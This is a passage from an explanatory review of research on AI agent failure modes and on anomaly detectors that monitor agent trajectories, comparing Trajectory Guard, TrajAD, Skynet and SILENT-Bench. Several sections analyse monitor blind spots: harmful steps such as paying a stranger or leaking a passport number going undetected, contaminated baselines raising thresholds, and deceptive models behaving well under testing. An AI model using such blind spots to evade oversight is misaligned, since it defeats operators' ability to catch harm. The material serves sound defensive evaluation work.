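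They sorted the questions by average reasoning length, or by number of actions for the coding tasks, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for all of these models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

Questions that take longer are usually harder too, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. To separate them, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each question at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was similar. For the coding tasks, this probably means the failed tests varied more among the longer runs.

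*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can justify several. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This objection matters less for anomaly detection because, whatever the cause, an operator can compare a run with trusted runs of similar length. However, if a harmful detour makes a run longer, a baseline fitted to long runs may be too loose to detect it.

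Length alone doesn't seem to make errors erratic. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A run that is unusually long for its task may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling.

Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance started out equal, averaging eight answers would cut error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.11. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical when an agent's actions change the world.

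### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors, but the mix of bias and variance in those errors depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with model size for easy questions but stayed level or rose for the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

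### How errors build up during a run

Hägele and colleagues did not test why errors become more erratic, but they suggest that variance builds up when nothing corrects it. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) contains a short proof of a similar claim. If each step adds random variation without changing the expected loss, then by the law of total variance each step adds a nonnegative term to the variance of the loss, so the variance never falls as the run gets longer.

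*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that each step off the usual path to a solution adds 22.7 percentage points to the chance that the next step will also be off it. The paper calls this compounding divergence. But if each step depended only on the one before, the effect would shrink to about 5 points after two steps and 1 point after three, so stray steps would cluster without getting steadily worse. Divergence would compound only if recovery became harder the further a run strayed, which the paper also reports.

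Longer tasks can also make outcomes more uniform. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) hypothesizes that outcomes vary much more on long tasks. But in its simple model, where each step fails independently with probability ε, variance peaks at about 1/ε steps and then falls. If ε is 1% and a single failed step ruins the run, about 90% of runs succeed at 10 steps, 37% at 100 and less than 1% at 500. Nearly all the 500-step runs fail, though they may go wrong at different points and in different ways.

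*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared only much later. It also cites a simulated vending business in which every model derailed in some runs by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in loops. A detector can spot a loop in the actions, but it has no unusual step to flag when an agent forgets an order.

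### The case for accidents

Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They reason that a language model has to learn in training to pursue a fixed goal. Small deviations also accumulate over a long run, and the agent often can't undo them. If future systems take on longer tasks, more of their failures should come from variance.

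The researchers don't claim that erratic systems are safe. They make an exception for goals that developers instill by mistake, for example by rewarding the wrong behavior. Their tasks had clear targets and little of this problem, so the results can't show how common it is. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the reward is badly chosen, and they call for more research on such rewards.

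### Whether inconsistent answers mean inconsistent goals

The best-known objection is that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is incoherent by the formula, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue harmful goals coherently. One of the paper's authors replied that this model would still be safer than one whose error was mostly bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would change between runs and over time.

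Another author conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence", although its abstract on the ICLR website still says "incoherence". The same author noted that the paper didn't study whether the errors within a single run are correlated. This gap matters because an agent could choose a different harmful goal in each run and pursue each one competently. Its errors would then look erratic across runs even though it behaved coherently within each one.

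RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well under measurement and pursue their own goals later. The author answered that such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. Under this definition, its failures count as bias once they happen, but the benchmarks can't record failures that the system withholds during testing. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a capable adversary could score as highly incoherent.

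RobertM points out that larger Gemma 3 models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. The author replied that two of the three main settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those was a survey of people's opinions about animals, organizations and AI models, and the other was the experiment with small networks. The evidence on model size from actual language models is therefore mixed. The finding about length is better supported, and RobertM accepts that the paper could have honestly reported it.

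Under the formula, making more mistakes does not necessarily raise error-incoherence, although another commenter called the length finding trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes. If every unit test on SWE-bench had the same pass rate, error-incoherence would equal that pass rate, so making all the tests harder would lower it.

Erratic outcomes can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of earlier information, agents that never check for a hazard, and agents whose values are wrong for the situation. It proposes repeating an important fact just before the decision, or offering a tool for gathering more information, to see which failures disappear. It predicts that lost information is the main cause on long tasks but reports no tests. The cause could affect detection, because an agent that skips a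 check may take only ordinary steps before a harmful one.

### What each kind of failure does to a baseline

Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistency in errors, and they stress in replies to critics that this is separate from how consistent successful runs are. Erratic failures on long tasks won't widen the baseline if the operator puts only successful runs in the trusted set, but they will if the operator accepts runs without checking them. Any extra variation among successful runs will also widen the baseline.

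The table below compares a detector whose trusted set contains a fault with one whose trusted set doesn't. The results are calculated from assumed bell curves, not measured on a real detector. As in the earlier example, normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold flags 1% of the trusted runs. Both faults have a mean score of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the consistent fault and 2 for the erratic one. When a fault is present, it makes up 20% of the trusted set. The last column shows recall for an unrelated danger whose scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 1.

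| Fault | In the trusted set | Threshold | Recall for the fault | Recall for the unrelated danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Absent | 2.33 | 91% | 95% |
| Erratic | Absent | 2.33 | 63% | 95% |
| Consistent | Present | 3.82 | 5% | 57% |
| Erratic | Present | 6.29 | 5% | 1% |

The detector catches the consistent fault more often than the erratic one, but only when the trusted set is free of the fault. The threshold flags 1% of all trusted runs, so if either fault makes up a fifth of them, the detector can flag at most 5% of its cases. The erratic fault interferes more with detecting the unrelated danger, because its extreme scores push the threshold so high that the detector misses almost every case.

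These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the consistent fault made up only 1% of the trusted set, recall for it would still be about 70%. Consistency can also make a fault harder to detect when it looks nearly normal. With a mean score of 2 and a clean trusted set, the detector would catch 25% of runs with the consistent fault and 43% of runs with the erratic one, because some erratic runs score far above the mean. Real erratic faults may also take forms that the trusted set doesn't contain, and a detector that uses several features could still catch some of them. Even with a clean trusted set, the detector would flag a harmless fault, such as giving up halfway through long tasks, as readily as a dangerous one with the same scores.

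*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a fault that could enter a trusted set unnoticed. A model's outputs gradually drift from the truth while staying consistent with each other and passing standard checks. Kinne, who founded a venture to detect this problem, argues that the bias-variance measure can't detect it. The measure would record the drift as bias if it had an up-to-date answer key, but a deployed agent seldom has one.

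## Detectors that learn normal trajectories: Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and Skynet

A behavioral detector without an answer key has to judge a run by its steps. Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and Skynet all appeared between January and September 2026. Trajectory Guard compares a run with its task and with the step sequences of normal runs. TrajAD is a language model trained on labeled examples of sound and faulty runs, and Skynet measures a run's distance from the closest of many kinds of normal run. Their developers did not report testing them on repeated runs of one agent on the same task. How well the detectors would handle an unstable agent depends on how they work and which runs their developers treated as normal.

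### Why an average hides a bad step

In *Trajectory Guard*, Laksh Advani, an independent researcher, first tried representing each run as a single embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Advani averaged the embeddings of each run's steps and gave the averages to three standard anomaly detectors, which reached F1 scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. On this test set, flagging every run would have scored 0.63.

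Averaging the steps of a run dilutes a bad one. Suppose that normal steps vary independently along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and that one bad step lies 6 away from their mean. In a run of four steps, the bad step moves the average by 1.5. The averages of normal four-step runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, so this is a shift of three standard deviations. In a run of 36 steps, the same bad step shifts the average by only one standard deviation. Taking the highest step score, as Naagarajan and Streif do, avoids this dilution, although longer runs are then more likely to cause a false alarm. An average also loses the order of the steps, so issuing a refund before reading the fare rules looks the same as issuing it afterward.

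Advani next trained the embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the model still ignored the order of steps, and training on one trajectory format made it worse on another.

### How Trajectory Guard reads a run

The final design encodes the task and the steps with separate networks. The task encoder compresses the task's 384-dimensional embedding into a 128-dimensional vector, v_t. A gated recurrent unit, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, turns the step embeddings into a second 128-dimensional vector, v_s. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the sequence of steps from v_s alone.

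Training minimizes a combined loss:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction

The contrastive loss compares each task with its own trajectory and with the trajectory of another task in the same batch:

L_contrastive = max(0, d(v_t, v_s) − d(v_t, v_o) + 1)

Here d is distance and v_o is the summary of the other trajectory. The loss is zero once the right trajectory is at least 1 closer to the task than the wrong one. If the right trajectory is at distance 0.4 and the wrong one is at 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the right trajectory closer or the wrong one further away.

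The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original step embeddings and the rebuilt ones. The networks train only on normal trajectories, so they should rebuild familiar sequences well and unusual ones poorly. On the validation set, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone, and 0.92 with both.

The two losses help detect different anomalies. If a customer asks for a refund and the agent carries out an ordinary seat change, the contrastive part should catch the mismatch. If the agent issues a refund before it looks up the booking, the steps fit the task but their order is unusual, so the decoder should reconstruct the sequence poorly. For the same reason, a harmless agent that often changes the order of its steps would cause false alarms unless the training data included those orders. A refund paid into a stranger's account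 would probably go undetected, because a different account number hardly changes the meaning of the step.

### What Trajectory Guard's test sets can show

Advani took 6,767 good trajectories from two public datasets. Galileo lists steps as plain commands for tasks in fields such as banking and telecoms, while AgentAlign records them as structured tool calls. Advani trained the detector on 5,752 of these trajectories and used the other 1,015 for tuning.

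For the synthetic tests, GPT-5 inserted one to three invalid steps into trajectories that the detector had not seen. One telecom run checked roaming charges, added international calling, upgraded a phone and transferred a landline number. GPT-5 added a search for new apps and a check for tower maintenance, which are out of place but harmless. Other insertions could be dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky path. The insertions also lengthen a run, so the detector could rely on length, which may not distinguish real anomalies from normal runs.

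| Test set | Normal runs | Anomalous runs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo, synthetic anomalies | 250 | 248 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | about 9% |
| AgentAlign, synthetic anomalies | 750 | 588 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | about 4% |
| RAS-Eval, external | 0 | 3,802 | – | 0.86 | – | unknown |
| Who&When, external | 0 | 184 | – | 0.92 | – | unknown |

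Advani doesn't report false-positive rates, so the last column is calculated from the counts, precision and recall. The false-positive rate across the two synthetic sets is about 5%, so if one run in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2% of the alarms would come from dangerous runs. Advani chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set in which half the runs were anomalous. An operator who expects far fewer anomalies would want a higher threshold, which would lower recall by an unknown amount.

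RAS-Eval is a security benchmark, and Who&When contains failure logs from multi-agent systems. The test included no normal runs from either, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also points out, so a detector that flagged every run would have a recall of 1.00 on both. The results therefore can't show whether Trajectory Guard recognized the failures or flagged the runs because they differed from its training data.

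Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes this to the summary vector, which has 128 numbers however long the run is. The decoder has too little information to rebuild a long normal run accurately, so the detector flags more normal runs as anomalies and precision falls. These false alarms would occur even if the agent behaved identically every time, and an operator could mistake them for a sign that the agent becomes erratic on long tasks.

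Trajectory Guard's main advantage over a language model judge is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a GPU, while three judges that Advani called through online services took 557 to 735 milliseconds. The most accurate judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 of 0.95 on the synthetic sets, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

### Redundant steps as anomalies

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an anomaly as a flaw in how the agent carries out a task, even if the task succeeds. It covers three types of anomaly. Task failure is caused by faulty reasoning or a wrong action. Process inefficiency occurs when a shorter trajectory would have achieved the same outcome, so loops and detours both count. Unwarranted continuation occurs when the agent carries on although the task is finished or impossible. By this standard, a detector is correct to flag an erratic but harmless agent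 that wanders before it finishes.

To train a detector, Liu and colleagues built a dataset called TrajBench from AgentBank, a collection of expert trajectories covering reasoning, math, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. A language model checked the reasoning in 37,625 trajectories, and 34,436 passed. For each of these, the researchers altered one step, usually in the middle, and had a language model continue the run from there. To create an inefficient run, for example, they inserted a loop or detour that left the outcome unchanged. Knowing which step they had altered let them label the error and its location automatically. The finished dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the anomaly categories and 94.5% of the locations.

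TrajAD is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Liu and colleagues trained on this data. It reads a trajectory and outputs a verdict and the step where any error began. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. Since half the test runs were normal, roughly one verdict in six was wrong.

Finding the faulty step was harder. TrajAD identified the exact step, with a recognizable description of the error, in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues required a description because models could locate the right step about 71.5% of the time without identifying the error. When they left the simulated physical tasks out of the training data, macro-F1 on those tasks fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%, but accuracy in locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

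Liu and colleagues intend an agent to return to the point before the error and try again. This saves work if the error is a loop, but it can't undo a refund that the airline has already paid. A false alarm also interrupts a run that has no error. The normal half of TrajBench contains only filtered expert trajectories, so it includes no ordinary successful runs, such as one in which the agent searches twice for the same booking. On an unstable agent, TrajAD would probably raise many alarms that fit its own definition of an anomaly but are of little use to someone looking for danger.

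*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TrajAD needs labeled data and must run a language model for every check. It also cites a different classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of benign data. High accuracy on synthetic labels therefore doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate in use.

### Inefficient runs and dangerous runs

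Other definitions of inefficiency allow more harmless variation. *BenchTrace* (2026) counts a route through a text-based game as inefficient only if the agent takes more than twice as many steps between two milestones as a reference solution. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) counts a run in a simulated household or laboratory as looping if the agent repeats an action at least five times in a row, or if one action makes up at least half of all steps. The table applies these rules to the airline's refund, for which the shortest normal run has four calls.

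| Refund run | Calls | A shorter run exists | Over twice the reference length | Looping | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the fare rules twice | 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reads the fare rules seven times in a row | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays a stranger | 4 | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the efficiency rules identifies the dangerous run. TrajAD could still flag it as a task failure, because the customer didn't get the refund. Its categories fit less well when the agent completes the task and also does harm. Suppose the agent pays the right customer and then emails the passenger's passport number to an outsider. If the outcome is the completed refund, a shorter trajectory would have achieved the same outcome, so the leak counts as inefficiency, the same category as reading the fare rules twice. If a customer asks for a fraudulent refund and the agent pays it in four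 calls, the run may not fit any category, since the task was possible and the agent completed it efficiently.

*AgentAtlas* (2026) treats looping as one kind of failure and warns separately that an agent may reach a correct final state by an unsafe path. To use a detector such as TrajAD for safety, an operator would need labels for unsafe paths, which more examples of loops would not provide.

### How Skynet represents a run

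In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a detector on normal runs alone. They turn each run into a graph with steps as nodes and edges between steps that follow one another, pass data, delegate work or exchange messages. In the refund example, an edge would run from the booking lookup to the payment, because the payment uses the booking's details. If the agent took those details from a customer's email instead, the graph would differ even if the steps were the same.

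A semantic encoder encodes the features of each step, including its action type, the tool used, the role of the agent that took it and whether it succeeded. A structural encoder encodes how the steps connect, such as how many other steps depend on each one. Zhang and colleagues keep the encoders separate because an attack may change the flow of data while the actions look ordinary, and a mistake may change the actions while the flow of data looks ordinary.

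The training procedure specifies which variation is harmless. Zhang and colleagues make altered copies of each normal graph by rewording notes, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, or cutting the run short. They also make faulty copies, each with a small change that breaks one regularity: an agent acts outside its role, a step uses data from the wrong source, a handoff between agents is missing or misplaced, or a loop runs too long. Training moves the harmless copies toward the original and the faulty ones away from it.

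Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeat similar actions in a different order, and the reordered copies should make Skynet less sensitive to this kind of instability. Skynet's treatment of loops has the opposite effect, because an agent that retries harmlessly more often than in the training runs will look anomalous.

### Several kinds of normal

Agents can complete tasks in several legitimate ways, so Skynet doesn't compare every run with a single average. It joins the outputs of the two encoders into one vector z(G) for each graph G. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the training runs into 150 groups of similar runs, called modes, and finds the center c_k of each. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest center:

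S(G) = min_k ‖z(G) − c_k‖²

Like Naagarajan and Streif, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile of the normal runs' scores, aiming to flag fewer than 1% of normal runs.

A one-dimensional example shows why modes matter. Suppose the airline's agent handles half of its refunds alone and passes part of the work to a second agent in the other half. A detector reduces each run to one number, and these two modes center on 0 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve fitted to all the runs centers on 3, and its variance is 1 within the modes plus 9 between them, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2. A dangerous run at 3 looks normal under this curve, even though it is three of the modes' own standard deviations from either mode, where normal runs are rare. The most typical refund handled alone, at 0, looks less normal because it lies almost one standard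 deviation from the curve's center.

In the table, the single curve and the two-mode baseline each flag about 1% of these normal runs. The two-mode baseline does this by flagging any run more than 2.58 from the nearest center. The last two rows keep that threshold and add a third mode.

| Baseline | Accepted values | Total width | Run at 3 | Run at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single curve centered at 3 | −2.33 to 8.33 | 10.7 | Accepted | Flagged |
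| Modes at 0 and 6 | −2.58 to 2.58, 3.42 to 8.58 | 10.3 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Modes at 0, 6 and 12 | −2.58 to 2.58, 3.42 to 8.58, 9.42 to 14.58 | 15.5 | Flagged | Accepted |
| Modes at 0, 3 and 6 | −2.58 to 8.58 | 11.2 | Accepted | Flagged |

With two modes, the detector catches the run at 3, but the gap between the accepted regions is narrow. If dangerous runs were spread around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the detector would catch only about a third of them. Each new mode also enlarges the accepted region, so adding one at 12 would make the detector miss a dangerous run at 12, and adding one at 3 would close the gap completely.

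The region grows when the new modes cover behavior previously outside the baseline, such as that of a more erratic agent. Splitting the same training runs into more groups can shrink the region, because each run is then closer to a center and the threshold falls. If every training run had its own mode, all the training scores would be zero, and the detector would flag nearly every new run.

Modes therefore work best when an unstable agent switches among a few distinct patterns of behavior. Mehta's agents, which averaged two to four action sequences per question, may come close to this. If behavior varies continuously, the modes will cover the whole range and leave few gaps where a dangerous run could stand out. Skynet also accepts a run close to any mode, and its score, unlike Trajectory Guard's training loss, has no separate term for how well the run matches the request. It might therefore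 accept an ordinary seat change when the customer asked for a refund.

### Skynet's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet on 562 normal runs and on anomalies from three public benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench contains unsafe behavior, AgentErrorBench contains failures without an attacker, and ATBench contains a broad range of unsafe runs.

| Benchmark | Anomalous runs | Recall | False-positive rate |
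|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 100% | 0.89% |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | 100% | 0.89% |
| ATBench | 497 | 82.7% | 0.89% |
| All three combined | 808 | 89.4% | 0.89% |

The false-positive rate is the same in every row because every row uses the same 562 normal runs, of which Skynet flagged five. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.1%, even for new runs from the same source.

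On ATBench, recall depended on where the danger came from. Skynet caught all 25 runs with malicious tools and 95% of those with a harmful instruction in the user's prompt. It caught 74% of runs with a harmful instruction hidden in material the agent read, and 76% of those where the agent itself was at fault. Zhang and colleagues explain that the runs in these last two groups look most like normal ones, and they recommend adding checks of the content.

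An alarm doesn't show whether an agent is merely failing or doing something dangerous. Of the 200 failures in AgentErrorBench, 46 were inefficient plans, and Skynet flagged all of them under the same rule that caught the malicious tools. Zhang and colleagues present this breadth as a strength, but an operator would still have to work out which alarms signal danger.

To test whether multiple modes help, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 modes with one. Recall on the combined set fell from 94.8% to 65.6%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.71%. This is good evidence that a single center fits the normal runs badly. The evidence for the other components is weaker. Removing the structural encoder, the faulty copies or the workflow-based alterations lowered recall by 1 to 4 points, but the full detector's recall differed by 5.4 points between this experiment (94.8%) and the main one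 (89.4%) on the same data.

### Whether Skynet detects danger or a change of dataset

All of Skynet's normal runs came from one source and all its anomalies from others, a weakness that *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* also notes. The normal runs come from the data in *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and cover household chores, science experiments and online shopping in text-based simulations. ATBench's runs use 1,954 tools, many modeled on public web services. A detector could tell a household chore from a call to a web service without any information about danger.

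For the graph detectors they compared with Skynet, Zhang and colleagues removed the raw text and adjusted for graph size so that neither could reveal a run's source. They kept the tool, role and type of action, which could still reveal it. They also argue that using benchmarks from independent groups avoids the bias of designing a detector and its test together. This is a fair point about the anomalies, but it doesn't address the lack of normal runs from the same benchmarks.

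Some results suggest that the source of a run affects the scores. Four other graph-based or trace-based detectors also caught 98% to 100% of the anomalies in Agent-SafetyBench, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that broad shifts in the traces make the focused benchmarks easy. One of the four, GUARDIAN, caught only 18% of the anomalies in ATBench. But Skynet's recall on ATBench was lower for attacks hidden in ordinary material, which suggests that its score reflects more than the source. If it had simply flagged every run from an unfamiliar source, its recall would have been close to 100% for every kind of risk.

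AgentErrorBench offers a closer comparison because some of its failures come from the same household and shopping simulations as the normal runs. However, the failures and the normal runs were produced differently. *AgentDebug*, which introduced the benchmark, says its failures come from real agent runs. The normal runs, from Song and colleagues, are human demonstrations, ideal paths from a search algorithm, and high-reward GPT-4 shopping runs. Skynet's perfect recall could therefore mean that it recognizes failure, or only that it distinguishes ordinary agent runs from expert demonstrations. Testing it on successful runs by the agents that produced the failures would help to settle this.

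Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet only on the 497 unsafe runs in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which also contains 503 safe runs. The benchmark has safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. If Skynet flagged the safe versions almost as often as the unsafe ones, its recall would mostly reflect how unfamiliar the runs were to it.

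Language models often misclassify runs when the safe and unsafe ones come from the same source. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of ATBench's unsafe runs with 68.5% precision, which implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe runs. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71.0% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. These models weren't trained on normal runs, so their results aren't directly comparable with Skynet's. Even so, a false-positive rate below 1% on household and shopping tasks doesn't imply a similar rate on ATBench's safe runs.

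The choice of normal runs matters even more for an unstable agent. When Song and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the same simulations, it succeeded on 43% of household tasks and 34% of shopping tasks. Newer agents do better, but their ordinary runs may still contain wrong turns and repeated searches that expert demonstrations lack. A threshold fitted to the demonstrations could flag many of those runs, and refitting it to ordinary runs might lower Skynet's recall.

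## SILENT-Bench: distance from successful runs and the effect of a stale baseline

Skynet's normal and anomalous runs came from different sources, so its results may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Naagarajan and Streif largely avoid this problem with SILENT-Bench, where the same agent succeeds in some customer-service runs and fails in others. Their detector learns only from a trusted set of successful runs. They also tested the detector when the simulated customer changes, when the agent's settings change but the baseline doesn't, and when failed runs get into the trusted set.

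### Customer-service tasks and silent failures

The tasks come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). One language model plays a customer, and the agent serves that customer using a fixed set of tools and a list of company rules. Airline tasks involve bookings, cancellations and itinerary changes, while retail tasks involve orders, returns and exchanges. At the end of a run, the benchmark compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The two must match for the agent to succeed, and on some tasks its replies must also contain certain text.

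A silent failure is a run that misses the goal but ends without a crash or an error, often with a fluent reply. Naagarajan and Streif call the failure an omission if the agent stops while the goal is still within reach, and a harmful action if some step puts the goal out of reach, as canceling the wrong flight might. In one omission, the agent looked up a customer's details and then politely transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change to the reservation.

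To tell the two apart, they replayed each failed run and checked at every point whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. A step made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. This definition of harm misses any harmful action that leaves the database unchanged, such as emailing a passenger's passport number to a stranger.

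### What counts as a success

The agent in the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs (46 of 200 airline runs and 18 of 460 retail runs). These 64 runs are the trusted set.

Some of the successful runs may be ones in which the agent did very little. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because the correct outcome of some tasks is an unchanged database. The Llama agent had lower success rates, 23% on airline tasks and 4% on retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as an omission. A baseline that includes many such runs would make giving up look partly normal and would show little about how a competent agent's runs vary.

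The simulated customer also breaks the rules for its role in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks, according to *UserProxyBench* (2026). Part of the variation in the trusted set therefore comes from the customer rather than the agent.

### How the detector scores a run

At each step, the detector reads the activations of the model's final layer just before the agent starts to write. Call this list of numbers h_t and its length d, which is 4,096 for the Llama model. The baseline consists of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over the steps of the trusted runs. The score of a step is

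z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

The formula measures how many standard deviations each number is from its mean, squares these distances, averages the squares and takes the square root. For three numbers at distances of 1, 2 and 2, the score would be √((1 + 4 + 4)/3), or about 1.73. A typical trusted step scores about 1.

Because the score averages over thousands of numbers, it responds mainly to broad changes. If one of the 4,096 numbers is 10 standard deviations from its mean and the others are 1 away, the score rises only from 1 to 1.01. If every number is 1.2 away, the score is 1.2. Instability in a few numbers will therefore cause few false alarms, but the score will also miss a danger that affects only a few. The failures in SILENT-Bench seem to affect many numbers at once. When Naagarajan and Streif searched the activations for individual features that separate failures from successes, the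 best one had an AUROC of 0.63 on τ-bench, compared with 0.80 for the full distance.

A run's score is its highest step score, and the threshold is set to flag 10% of the trusted runs. Naagarajan and Streif chose this scoring rule in advance and kept it, although it was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. It did better on agent tasks than on math problems. In one set of τ-bench runs, it had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.651 for the average step score, probably because averaging dilutes a single odd step.

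Their text detector similarly computes one embedding from all the agent's messages in a run and measures its distance from the average embedding of the trusted runs. A fused detector uses the trusted runs to standardize the internal distance, the text distance and a check for tool errors, then adds them with equal weight.

### Results on repeated runs

The 660 runs come from four passes through the tasks at a temperature of 0.7, so both successes and failures include run-to-run variation. Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the baseline before scoring it.

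| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

The internal detector's 95% confidence interval is 0.708 to 0.857. It leads the text detector by 0.236 across all runs, but by only 0.089 on airline tasks and 0.182 on retail tasks, so some of the overall gap comes from combining the two domains. On airline tasks, counting steps worked almost as well as reading the activations.

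Transcript length explains part of the internal detector's success. When Naagarajan and Streif controlled for length, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.679. An agent that takes harmless detours before reaching a correct result would therefore probably score higher than one that goes straight there.

Random sampling alone had little effect on the internal detector. On airline tasks, its AUROC was 0.799 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. It was 0.824 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.783 at 0.7. Each test used a baseline from runs at the same temperature, and the differences are within the noise. The detector therefore seems to keep most of its ability to rank runs when the trusted set already includes run-to-run variation. Naagarajan and Streif don't report how much scores vary across repeated successes on a single task, so it is unclear how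 much this variation widened the baseline.

SILENT-Bench also used another language model, Mistral-Small-24B, to judge whether each run had failed. It labeled 99% of the runs failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.433, no better than chance. The judge saw only the conversation, which doesn't show whether the database ended in the right state.

The internal detector was much weaker on failures without surface signs. After Naagarajan and Streif removed runs in which a tool returned an error, they had 73 failures to compare with 62 successes. The internal detector's AUROC was 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720, and the text detector's was 0.582, with an interval that includes chance. If the scores of successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.787 would catch about 44% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate,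 and one with an AUROC of 0.624 would catch about 20%.

### Changing the simulated customer

Naagarajan and Streif next compared runs in which GPT-4o played the customer with runs in which a local Qwen model did. The agent used greedy decoding in both. The text detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 with GPT-4o to 0.547 with Qwen, while the internal detector's rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. The text detector uses only the agent's messages, but the agent writes them in reply to the customer, so a different customer can change them even if the agent is unchanged.

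The smaller number of successful runs may also explain some of the drop. The GPT-4o runs included 21 successes, but the Qwen runs included only 13, four of them on retail tasks. On airline tasks alone, the text detector still had an AUROC of 0.745 with the Qwen customer, so much of the loss seems to come from the retail tasks or from combining the two domains.

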